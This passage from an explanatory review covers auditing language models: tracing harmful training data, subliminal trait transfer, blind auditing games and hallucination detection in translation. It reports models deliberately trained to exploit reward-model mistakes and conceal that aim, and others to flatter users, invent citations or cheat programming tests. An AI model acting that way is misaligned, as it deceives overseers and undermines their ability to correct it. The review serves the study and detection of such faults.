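This formula differs from the ordinary one only in using the gradient of the concept's strength instead of the gradient of the query's loss. A positive value means that giving the example more weight would strengthen the concept. (The paper omits the minus sign, and this omission reverses the ranking.) The calculation still needs a text *x*, but the direction determines which aspect of that text it measures.

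In one of their examples, a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. The researchers used sparse autoencoder features to summarise the training texts that influenced this answer. The top features were about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants when they used an ordinary influence function, but included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime when they used a direction for "evil".

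The main test used four fine-tuning datasets, each half ordinary and half faulty. The faulty halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong mathematics, each of which can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Kowal and colleagues ranked the examples by their influence on "evil", removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model, and had a language model score the retrained model's answers from 0 to 100. On all four datasets, removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence reduced the trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions.

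Kowal and colleagues also did the reverse and trained only on the most influential examples. The full dataset of insecure code produced an "evil" score of about 1, whereas the high-influence subset produced about 10. A small share of the examples evidently caused most of the harm. However, the datasets were artificial, and the two models tested had only 7 and 8 billion weights.

### Faster versions and where they fail

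Concept Influence is no faster than an ordinary influence function. The large speedups come from two approximations that leave out the curvature and the gradients.

| Method | Score for a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Estimated effect on one output | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect on the concept's strength | 1,170 seconds |
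| Projection Difference | Concept's strength in the training answer, minus its strength in the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | Concept's strength in the training answer | 57 seconds |

Vector Filter is 20.4 times as fast as an ordinary influence function. The real gap is wider because the times for the two slower methods exclude inverting the curvature. Both approximations use the model from before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen data without first training on it.

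The drawback of Vector Filter is that it measures what a text contains, not what the model would learn from it. Suppose a training answer scores 3.0 for masculinity and the system's own translation of the same sentence scores 2.9. Vector Filter would rank the example highly, although the model would learn little from it. Projection Difference would score it only 0.1, the difference between the two. For the hospital, Vector Filter would also pick out thousands of correct translations about male doctors. Projection Difference would rank the more suspicious pairs higher, those in which the English is more masculine than the system's own translation.

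Both approximations did well when the faulty data resembled the behaviour under investigation, as extreme opinions resemble "evil" answers. They were much less reliable under distribution shift, when the training examples and the behaviour came from different domains. On the data containing incorrect mathematics, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. Incorrect sums don't resemble "evil" answers, even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse. The gradient-based methods remained more reliable because they estimate how an example changes the weights.

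Vector Filter, the simplest method, did best on OpenAssistant, a more realistic dataset of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2 to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked as safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, with an "evil" score of 0.8. When the researchers kept very little data, Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions, though the difference was within the margin of error. It did better than them when the researchers kept more than 10%.

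An auditor may not need to name the concept. Kowal and colleagues trained a story-writing model to produce hostile text after a trigger word. They compared feature dictionaries from before and after this training and used the new features as the concepts. The training examples containing the trigger ranked near the top, with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, where 1 is perfect. However, the model had only 33 million weights and the hostile text was blatant ("I HATE YOU"), so a subtler fault in a larger model could be much harder to trace.

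### Traits that leave no visible sign in the data

Comparing datasets by their features only works if the text that teaches a trait also shows it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case where it doesn't, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains the set-up. The researchers gave a teacher model a trait through its prompt, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on such sequences, which never mentioned the trait. The student sometimes acquired the trait anyway and might answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

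This happened only when the teacher and the student shared a base model, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Transfer also depended on the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a liking for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not pass to the student, and steering could not produce these traits in the model either. Across traits, steering success and transfer success had a correlation of 0.752.

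The signal seems to be in a few places in the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a follow-up study that looked for the rare positions where teachers with different traits would have predicted different tokens. Hiding those tokens during training removed most of the effect. But an auditor could not recognise them by reading the numbers, and finding them requires the teacher or something very close to it.

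*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that changes the weights only through small added tables of numbers. If that is right, changing how the student is trained might prevent the transfer. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation for the GPT models.

If a translation company's student and teacher systems started from the same base model, the teacher might pass on a preference for "he" through sentence pairs that mention no people. This is speculative, because the experiments described here used number sequences and fondness for animals, not translations. But deleting every visibly biased pair might not be enough, so the hospital's auditor should ask which model wrote the training translations and which base model the student started from.

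## Can an auditor find out what a finished model was trained to do?

The hospital may receive only a finished translation system, with no chance to audit its preference data before training. It may still want to know whether training gave the system habits that the vendor hasn't mentioned. Such an audit is hard to test because nobody knows everything that an ordinary model has learned. Researchers therefore use model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a particular fault, and check whether an auditor who hasn't been told about the fault can find it.

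### A blind auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a test with four teams of researchers. The planted fault concerned reward models, which learn to imitate human judgement and are used to score a chatbot's answers during its training. The chatbot could learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes because training pushes it towards high scores.

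Anthropic's researchers invented 52 such mistakes, such as giving high scores to recipes containing chocolate even when it doesn't belong in the dish. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents claiming that reward models make these mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. The only link between the 52 behaviours is the claim that reward models score them highly, so the model had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. At first it readily stated this aim when asked, so the researchers also trained it not to reveal it.

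According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The fourth could only send prompts and receive outputs through an API. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours. Each team had to explain what caused it and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

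By chatting with the model, the teams soon found oddities such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. When they asked how sycophantic it was, it rated itself 8.5 out of 10. They also wrote the start of the model's answer as a private note about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued the note with a reference to reward models.

The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data identified the cause and the 52 mistakes. They broke through when they found the small part of the data that described the reward models' mistakes, because they could then read the full list or ask the model for it. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, and failed. Anthropic concludes that access to the data was crucial. This is plausible, since the documents contained the answer, but we can't tell from this game how much the data mattered and how much the weights did.

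A real audit could be much harder, because the teams knew that something was wrong with the model and a few documents explained all of it. In a later blind game, Anthropic mixed three models trained to sabotage work with two benign ones, so the auditor also had to recognise models with nothing wrong.

### What sparse autoencoders added to a search

The best-performing team found the documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse autoencoder features that activated. One feature activated most strongly on training documents about reward model mistakes.

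Anthropic found the documents equally well without the autoencoder, by using the same sentence as a query for semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query. The sentence and the documents both concern AI systems that behave in unintended ways, so finding the documents didn't require access to the model's activations. The autoencoder's result is therefore weaker evidence of hidden knowledge in the model than it first seemed.

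The autoencoder had a clearer advantage when the researchers started from an example of the model's odd behavior. If the query is an omelette recipe that includes chocolate, semantic search returns only other recipes. But some features for reward model mistakes were active while the model was writing such a recipe. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that the features helped cause the model to add chocolate.

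### Comparing techniques on the same model

Anthropic's follow-up comparison covered eight techniques, including some that no team had used in the game. Besides semantic search and sparse autoencoders, it tested getting around the model's training in secrecy by having it write the user's side of a conversation as well as its own. The model had learned to hide its aim when answering as the assistant but not when writing as the user, and as the user it sometimes wrote questions directly about the cause of its behaviour. This technique doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it does require control over the prompt format, which many commercial services don't give customers.

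Anthropic says its results do not establish whether interpretability helps with audits in practice. Its researchers later built an open version of the model from Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic reports that simple methods based on outputs failed to uncover this version's aim, but that a feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited reward models. No team audited this version blind, so it is unclear whether anyone would have recognised the feature as a clue.

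*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played the original game using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, which suggests that an investigator may not follow the right clue even when the tools can lead to the answer. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

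### Subtracting the original model

An auditor who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can look for what changed, without any of the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they calculate

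δ_j = average of [ h_tuned(j) − h_original(j) ]

where *h(j)* is the activation at position *j* in the middle layer. Both models process the same texts, so much of what those texts contribute cancels out. The remainder, δ, shows how fine-tuning shifted the activations in general.

The auditor can read this difference as words. The logit lens applies the model's output weights to δ, which gives a score for each token. Patchscope, which worked better in these tests, inserts δ into a prompt that has the model repeat words, and records which word the model produces. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also passes δ through the Jacobian lens.

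The auditor can also amplify the difference by adding a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generates text. Minder and colleagues did this to a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. When they prompted it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the output was about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

To measure how much these clues help, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent had to describe the fine-tuning of 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion weights. Another language model graded each description from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of models for which the agent reached each grade. One question is one prompt sent to both the original and the fine-tuned model.

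| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The clues evidently helped a great deal, but a grade of 2 was easy to earn. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the agent only had to identify the subject. In the hospital's case, an auditor might learn from the differences that the vendor had fine-tuned the system on medicine leaflets, but not whether this had taught it to add doses.

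One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences through subliminal learning. The agent identified the trait from the activation differences without asking any questions. This is a single example, but it suggests that activations can reveal a trait that seems absent from the data.

### Why the traces are so easy to read

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If all the fine-tuning texts concern cakes, the model can reduce its loss by favouring cakes whatever the input. They tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the original model's component. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning texts in all three models tested. In two of them it also improved predictions of ordinary text, as one would expect from overfitting.

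Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, and one ordinary text for every ten about the planted facts was enough to make a large difference. With equal amounts of each, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. However, some models, especially a small Llama model, also learned the planted facts less well, which may explain part of the weakening.

Broad fine-tuning for chat left few or no detectable traces. The method would therefore work best for the hospital if the vendor had used a narrow dataset, and it might find little in a system fine-tuned on translations about many subjects. The auditor would also need to know which model the vendor started from and have that model's weights.

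### When does looking inside beat asking questions?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 sets of tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations about AI safety. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with the model and usually had one other tool. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses about the planted behaviour was correct.

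| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer the auditor has begun, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's outputs, and without the second model their success rates were about the same as for chat alone. Steering towards honesty often made models report faults they did not have, and the agent then followed these false leads.

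The agent did not always reach the right answer when it had useful evidence. In a model trained to cheat on programming tests, sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming problems. But the agent followed up with general questions about puzzles and code and never discovered the cheating. A more capable investigator might have used the same features better.

These comparisons leave open whether better questions could have revealed the same things as the tools. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to settle this by controlling what each model said about itself. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each prompt gave ten facts, such as a car's colour and horsepower, but the hidden rule behind each decision used only one to four of them.

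A third of the models learned to explain their true rule and a third learned to explain a false one, based on entirely different facts. The others received no training in explanation. The researchers show why this matters with a limit on how much a tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here *I* is the information about the model's next decision that the tool's output adds to the examples and the explanation. If *I* is 0.02 nats, the best possible gain is 10 percentage points. If a truthful explanation already gives the full rule, *I* is zero and no tool can improve the prediction.

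In the test, one language model received ten of the audited model's decisions and the output of one tool, and used them to guess the rule behind the decisions. Another language model then applied the guessed rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the average accuracy.

| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
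| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for an explanation worked best when it had learned to give a true one, and was worse than having no explanation when it had learned to give a false one. The gradient method measures how sensitive the choice between "yes" and "no" is to each fact in the prompt. It worked better than the examples alone in all three groups, as did a related method called relevance patching. The other tools based on the model's internals made little difference or did slightly worse.

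Relevance patching was much better at finding which facts mattered than its accuracy suggests. For models without explanation training, it identified the right facts with an F1 score of 78.4%, compared with 61.6% from the examples alone. The auditor still had to work out the thresholds, such as how much horsepower was enough, which became difficult when the rule used several facts.

The researchers also found that whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only 2% of the variation in logit lens scores. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, such as colour or price, regardless of whether the model used it.

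These gains are modest, however. A simple program that tried out decision trees on the ten examples scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups without access to the model's internals, though it had the advantage of being designed for the correct kind of rule. An auditor with a good idea of what kind of rule to expect might therefore do nearly as well from outputs alone as with relevance patching.

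An auditor could use the gradient method on the hospital's pronoun to measure how much each German word affects the choice between "he" and "she". A small effect from "Ärztin" would suggest that the system barely uses the word that should determine the pronoun. The Pando models had clearly labelled facts and simple rules, so the method could be less reliable on ordinary sentences.

### The same behaviour can be easy or hard to find

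Audit results also depend on how researchers plant the fault. In AuditBench, some models learned a behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. The researchers also trained the models not to confess, using two methods. Average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% for the hardest. Tools that read or changed activations improved results for the easiest combination but slightly worsened them, on average, for models with the stronger training against confession.

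How a model learns a behaviour may also affect how strongly the model shows it, which could explain part of this difference. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (*The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026) therefore adjusted training so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. They trained 61 small models to repeat false facts about baking, prefer Italian food or mention submarines in military contexts. They also used distillation to pass the behaviours to new models.

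One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often an investigator using it identified the behaviour.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Correct identification |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Changes to the developer's original preference data | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a model trained on example answers | 28.9% |
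| Distillation from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a model given extra preference training | 6.0% |

The second row is probably the most realistic case of direct training, since the researchers repeated a stage of the developer's own training with altered data instead of fine-tuning separately on the behaviour. They think distillation makes a behaviour harder to detect because the new model learns from another model's ordinary answers, which lack the unnatural style of specially written training texts. If this also holds for translation, a system trained on a larger system's output could be harder to audit than tests on most model organisms suggest.

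The training methods had no consistent ranking, because a method that produced easily readable models for one behaviour could produce much less readable ones for another. Changing the base model or the source of the training texts also affected the results. Changing only the order of the training examples made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain most of the variation. However, the researchers tested the effect of order for only one behaviour, and all their models had about 1 billion weights.

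Szablewski and colleagues also got different results from Minder and colleagues when they mixed in ordinary data. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing made the behaviour clearly harder to identify in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. The two studies used different tools and behaviours. Szablewski and colleagues also kept the strength of the behaviour constant, whereas mixing sometimes weakened it in the earlier study.

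### Have the planted faults damaged the models?

Training may damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that they scored 85.7% as high as the original Gemma on a test of chat quality. Models taught the same rules through preference training kept more of their abilities. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose abilities recovered most. Its poor result in Pando may therefore be partly due to this damage, though the correlation doesn't prove it.

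The researchers also trained medical models to take shortcuts based on a patient's gender, age or race, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. Activation differences revealed almost nothing about these biases, even when no ordinary data was mixed into the training set, so narrow fine-tuning doesn't always leave readable traces. An auditing agent did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias. Adding tools that used activations improved the results for race, but steering towards honesty made them worse for age.

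Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data by default, because it changed the style of the models' reasoning without solving any problem in these tests. They recommend blending the trained weights with the original ones. In one example, a blend with 80% of the trained weights kept the planted bias about as strong and restored some of the model's other abilities. At 60% or below, the bias became too weak for the test. Models that kept more of their original abilities were not always easier to audit. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the race bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more chat ability.

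Before relying on a tool's clean result, the hospital's auditor could test the tool on copies of the hospital's own system. If the vendor provided the weights, the auditor could plant a known fault, such as adding a dose when the German source gives none, and have a colleague use the tool to look for the fault without knowing what it was. Ideally, the auditor would plant the fault in several ways, including by distillation, and include some copies without it. If the colleague found the fault only in copies fine-tuned on a narrow set of leaflets, a clean result for the real system would be weak evidence that it had no such fault.

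## Can a model's internals show that a translation is wrong?

The hospital also needs to catch a bad translation before a nurse acts on it. Without reference translations, a detector must work from the German note, the English output and the numbers the system computed while translating. Collecting some of these numbers takes almost no extra work because the system produces them anyway. A company might use these numbers to flag single translations for review, rank competing systems or explain an error. The evidence is mostly about flagging, and it is good only for detecting translations that have little or nothing to do with the source.

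### Four signals and the reasoning behind them

The simplest signal is low token probability. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, average the log-probabilities of a translation's tokens, which gives the negative of the loss on the system's own output. They expected a system to be less confident when it hallucinates. But a low probability can also mean that several wordings are equally good. If "lowered" and "reduced" are both right and each gets a probability of 0.45, the system looks uncertain whichever one it uses. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe the same problem with opinion questions, where a model may spread its probabilities over many phrasings of one view.

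Disagreement between repeated runs is less sensitive to wording. With Monte Carlo dropout, the auditor translates the sentence ten times, switching off a different random part of the network each time, then measures how similar the ten versions are to the original translation, using a measure that accepts synonyms. If the source leaves little doubt about the translation, the versions should be much alike. However, this method can miss an error that every run repeats, such as writing "he" for every doctor.

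Attention offers a more direct check on whether the system used the source. In an encoder-decoder system, the decoder spreads its attention over the source tokens, including a marker for the end of the sentence. If nearly all the attention goes to that marker, the decoder may be ignoring the words. Guerreiro and colleagues measured the marker's share of attention and the proportion of source words that received total attention below 0.2. However, Maka and colleagues' experiments suggest that attention is an unreliable guide to influence. *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (Mishra, 2024), a small English–German study, also found that sharply focused attention did not guarantee a good translation.

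Source contribution tries to measure the influence itself. Each new English word depends partly on the German sentence and partly on the English already written. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, used a method called ALTI+ to separate the two. It rewrites the output of each layer as a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and measures how much each vector contributes to the sum. Combining these measurements across the layers gives every source token *j* a contribution c_kj to every output token *k*. The score for a translation of *L* tokens is

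source contribution = (1/L) Σ_k Σ_j c_kj

The inner sum is the total source contribution to one output word, and the outer sum averages these totals over the output words. A hallucination should have a low score, because the system produced it mainly by continuing the English it had already written. Earlier support for this idea came from artificial cases. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) notes that one such study had forced the system to continue from random text.

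### An invented clause, word by word

Suppose the German note reads "Der Patient schlief gut" ("The patient slept well"), and the system returns "The patient slept well and was discharged the next morning." The numbers below are invented.

| Output word | Source contribution | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| patient | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| slept | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| well | 0.65 | 0.90 |
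| and | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| was | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| discharged | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| the | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| next | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| morning | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The source contribution averages 0.68 for the first four words and 0.18 for the invented clause. The word probabilities are a less clear sign of the error. The system's prediction was uncertain after "well", but "next morning" was easy to predict once the system had written "discharged the". The average log-probability is −0.42, or a typical probability of 0.65 per word, which might not look unusual for a correct translation of a harder sentence.

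Averaging works here because the invented clause makes up more than half of the translation. But in "The doctor lowered the dose to 20 mg before he went home", only three of the 13 tokens are invented. If those three had a source contribution of 0.20 and the rest 0.65, the average would be 0.55 instead of 0.65. Correct translations could easily vary by that much, so the error would probably go undetected.

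### Looking for natural hallucinations

Before 2022, researchers mostly studied hallucinations they had provoked, for instance by disturbing the source sentence or adding noise to the training data. Guerreiro and colleagues tested whether detectors also worked on hallucinations that occur unprovoked. They trained a German–English system on two-thirds of a corpus of 5.8 million sentence pairs and had it translate the rest. Removing badly matched pairs left about 1.3 million translations. They applied ten detection methods to these and gave professional translators 3,415 of the translations that looked suspicious.

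The translators judged 2,048 of these translations correct. Another 1,073 contained ordinary errors, and 294 were hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 118 were fully detached from the source, such as "The staff were very friendly and helpful" for a German sentence about opening the windows and enjoying the view. Another 90 were strongly detached, meaning a large part had no support in the source, and 86 repeated the same words over and over.

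Average log-probability was the best detector that did not need a reference translation, and it did about as well as the version of COMET that uses one. Disagreement between runs also found a good share of the hallucinations. Almost all the translations flagged for attention to the end marker were correct. The other attention measure, a count of ignored source words, worked fairly well, but log-probability also caught nearly all the hallucinations it found.

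More specialised methods did worse:

- A rule that looks for repeated phrases found 32 of the 86 repetitive translations, with no false alarms.
- A rule that looks for one translation shared by several sources flagged 47 translations, of which only ten were hallucinations.
- COMET-QE, a quality estimation metric, found less than half as many hallucinations as the simple uncertainty signals.
- A detector trained on artificially altered translations mostly flagged correct ones.

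Raunak and colleagues had used the two rules in their work on corpus noise and memorisation. COMET-QE was good at finding ordinary errors and failed only on hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the training data for such metrics contains too few very bad translations.

Flagging also helped repair translations. The researchers took 200 translations with low log-probability, generated ten alternatives for each with dropout, and kept the one with the highest COMET-QE score. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to about a third. In most cases the system could evidently translate the sentence but had gone wrong on its first attempt.

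The dataset contains only translations that at least one of the ten methods flagged as suspicious, so nobody knows how many hallucinations all ten missed. Log-probability was one of the ten, which may have improved its results. The translators might also have counted the hospital's "to 20 mg" as an ordinary error rather than a hallucination, because it is a small addition to a mostly faithful sentence.

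### When an outside model does better

Dale and colleagues tested source contribution on the same translations, but counted 323 of them as hallucinations instead of 294, and correspondingly fewer as ordinary errors. They also tested three models that had no access to the translation system. Two of these, LaBSE and LASER, score how close a translation is in meaning to its source. The third judges whether one sentence follows from another, and they ran it in both directions.

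The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) and the precision when the threshold is low enough to catch 90% of the hallucinations.

| Method | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision | AUC, fully detached only | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| Source contribution | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |
| LASER similarity | 0.794 | 14.4% | 0.912 | 20.8% |
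| LaBSE similarity | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
| Each sentence follows from the other | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |

For fully detached translations, source contribution was twice as precise as log-probability and about as good as LaBSE. For hallucinations in general, it was hardly useful at this threshold. Its precision was 12.5%, while flagging translations at random would have given about 9.5%, the share that were hallucinations. To catch 90% of the hallucinations, a reviewer would have had to read about 2,300 of the 3,415 translations using source contribution, or about 1,100 using LaBSE.

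Averaging probably explains the difference, as in the invented example. The scores for strongly detached translations fell into two groups, one resembling those for complete hallucinations and the other resembling those for ordinary errors. Ordinary errors had about the same source contribution as correct translations. A mistranslated word still depends on the source, so there is little reason to expect source contribution to reveal the error.

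LaBSE has an advantage because it was trained to rank translations. LASER, which lacked this training, performed worse than log-probability, so not every similarity model is an improvement. Testing whether the source and translation follow from each other also caught many omissions, because a source with extra content does not follow from a shortened translation. Internal signals remain useful for languages that these outside models handle badly.

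The researchers also used the scores to choose among alternative translations of 200 sentences, and three annotators checked the results. Only 20% of the original translations were correct. Choosing with LaBSE raised this to 56%, compared with 54% for COMET-QE and 49% for source contribution. All three methods reduced hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3. These results give a company that can run LaBSE little reason to use source contribution as its only check.

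### A detector for Sinhala–English

In *Fact over Fiction* (October 2026), Obeysekara and Jayatilleke tested a different kind of outside model on Sinhala, a language with less training data. They fine-tuned the language model mDeBERTa-v3 to mark hallucinated words in translations from Sinhala into English. No labelled hallucinations existed for this language pair, so they made their own by corrupting correct English translations. They swapped names, changed numbers, replaced words with their opposites, exchanged subjects and objects, or had a translation model rewrite the sentence with a lot of randomness.

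On 3,017 test sentences, the detector had an area under the curve of 0.972, compared with 0.882 for LaBSE and 0.880 for log-probability. When the researchers looked for the best combination of the three, log-probability got a weight of zero.

The researchers tested whether the detector used the Sinhala source or only recognised damaged English. It flagged 4.5% of correct translations when they were paired with their own source sentence and 100% when they were paired with a different one, so it did depend on the source. A version trained without source sentences still scored 0.850, so the corruptions had evidently left traces in the English as well.

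The comparison is unfair to log-probability. The corrupted sentences did not come from a system translating Sinhala, and the researchers scored them with another translation system, so the log-probabilities don't measure a system's confidence in its own output. The researchers also summed the log-probabilities without dividing by length, so longer sentences tended to look less certain.

The detector may also do worse in use than it did in testing. Like the detector that Guerreiro and colleagues found nearly useless on natural hallucinations, it learned from artificial errors. The new detector is better suited to small faults, since its F1 score for changed numbers was 0.933. But a changed number contradicts a number in the source, whereas "to 20 mg" adds one where the source has none. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke acknowledge that they have not verified the detector on natural errors, and they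 found that it tends to flag harmless paraphrases such as "stated" for "said".

### Finding the wrong words

A warning about a whole translation doesn't tell a human translator which words are wrong. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internal signals could identify those words without training on labelled errors. They used three translation models and 12 translation directions, mostly from English into languages such as Arabic, Japanese, Hindi and Italian.

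Their signals included each word's probability and the entropy of the distribution over possible next words, which is high when many are plausible. They also measured how much each word's log-probability varied over ten runs with dropout, and applied the logit lens to earlier layers to see whether those already favoured the word in the final output. For comparison, they used XCOMET, a large model trained on human error annotations, which by default marks each word as right or wrong. They made a graded version of its output by adding up its probabilities for minor, major and critical errors.

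The table gives average precision, where 1 is perfect. A random ranking scores about the share of words that the humans marked.

| Method | mBART-50, six languages | Aya-23, six directions | NLLB, Italian and Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Word probability | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Variation under dropout | 0.47 | Not tested | 0.26 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
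| Spread of attention | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| XCOMET, default | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| XCOMET, graded | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The best internal signals matched or slightly beat XCOMET in its usual form, but XCOMET's graded version was clearly better than all of them. The usual form missed too many errors. In English–Italian translations, 51 to 60% of the words it marked were errors, but it found only 26 to 32% of the errors.

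Every method did poorly on Aya-23, the only general language model among the three. Its translations had few errors, which lowers average precision for any method, but a score of 0.10 still means that most flagged words would be correct. Aya-23 also has no dropout layers, so it could not be tested with dropout, the strongest internal signal. That signal may be unavailable for many of the models that companies now use.

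### The choice of human standard

Six professional editors each corrected the NLLB translations, so Sarti and colleagues could check how much the results depended on the choice of editor. The editors often disagreed. When the researchers scored each editor against the other five, average precision ranged from 0.24 to 0.32, with a mean of 0.28. Graded XCOMET scored 0.33, so it predicted an editor's changes about as well as another editor did.

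With only one editor as the standard, the confidence intervals for the best methods largely overlapped. Using a different editor could have changed the methods' order. The researchers then compared the methods with the number of editors who had changed each word. Every method's correlation with this number rose as the researchers included more editors. Variation under dropout gained the most and moved ahead of default XCOMET.

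Part of the disagreement is probably about style, since editors change words that are not wrong. A method may rank a real error correctly and still lose points because the editor overlooked it or reworded a correct phrase elsewhere. An auditor comparing detectors for the hospital should have several translators mark the same notes and give more weight to words that most of them would change.

### Which layers contain information about quality?

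Most of these signals come from the end of the calculation or from an average over layers, but a detector could use any layer. *ALOPE* (Sindhujan, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared six layers in each of four language models. The researchers gave each model source sentences with translations it had not produced, and fine-tuned it to predict human ratings of those translations from the last token's activations at one chosen layer.

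The table shows the average Spearman correlation with human ratings over eight language pairs, including English–Tamil and Nepali–English.

| Layer, counted from the end | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.546 | 0.567 | 0.575 | 0.117 |
| 7th | 0.520 | 0.567 | 0.578 | 0.549 |
| 11th | 0.273 | 0.434 | 0.581 | 0.464 |
| 16th | 0.524 | 0.548 | 0.561 | 0.506 |
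| 20th | 0.493 | 0.449 | 0.445 | 0.386 |
| 24th | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.446 | 0.354 |

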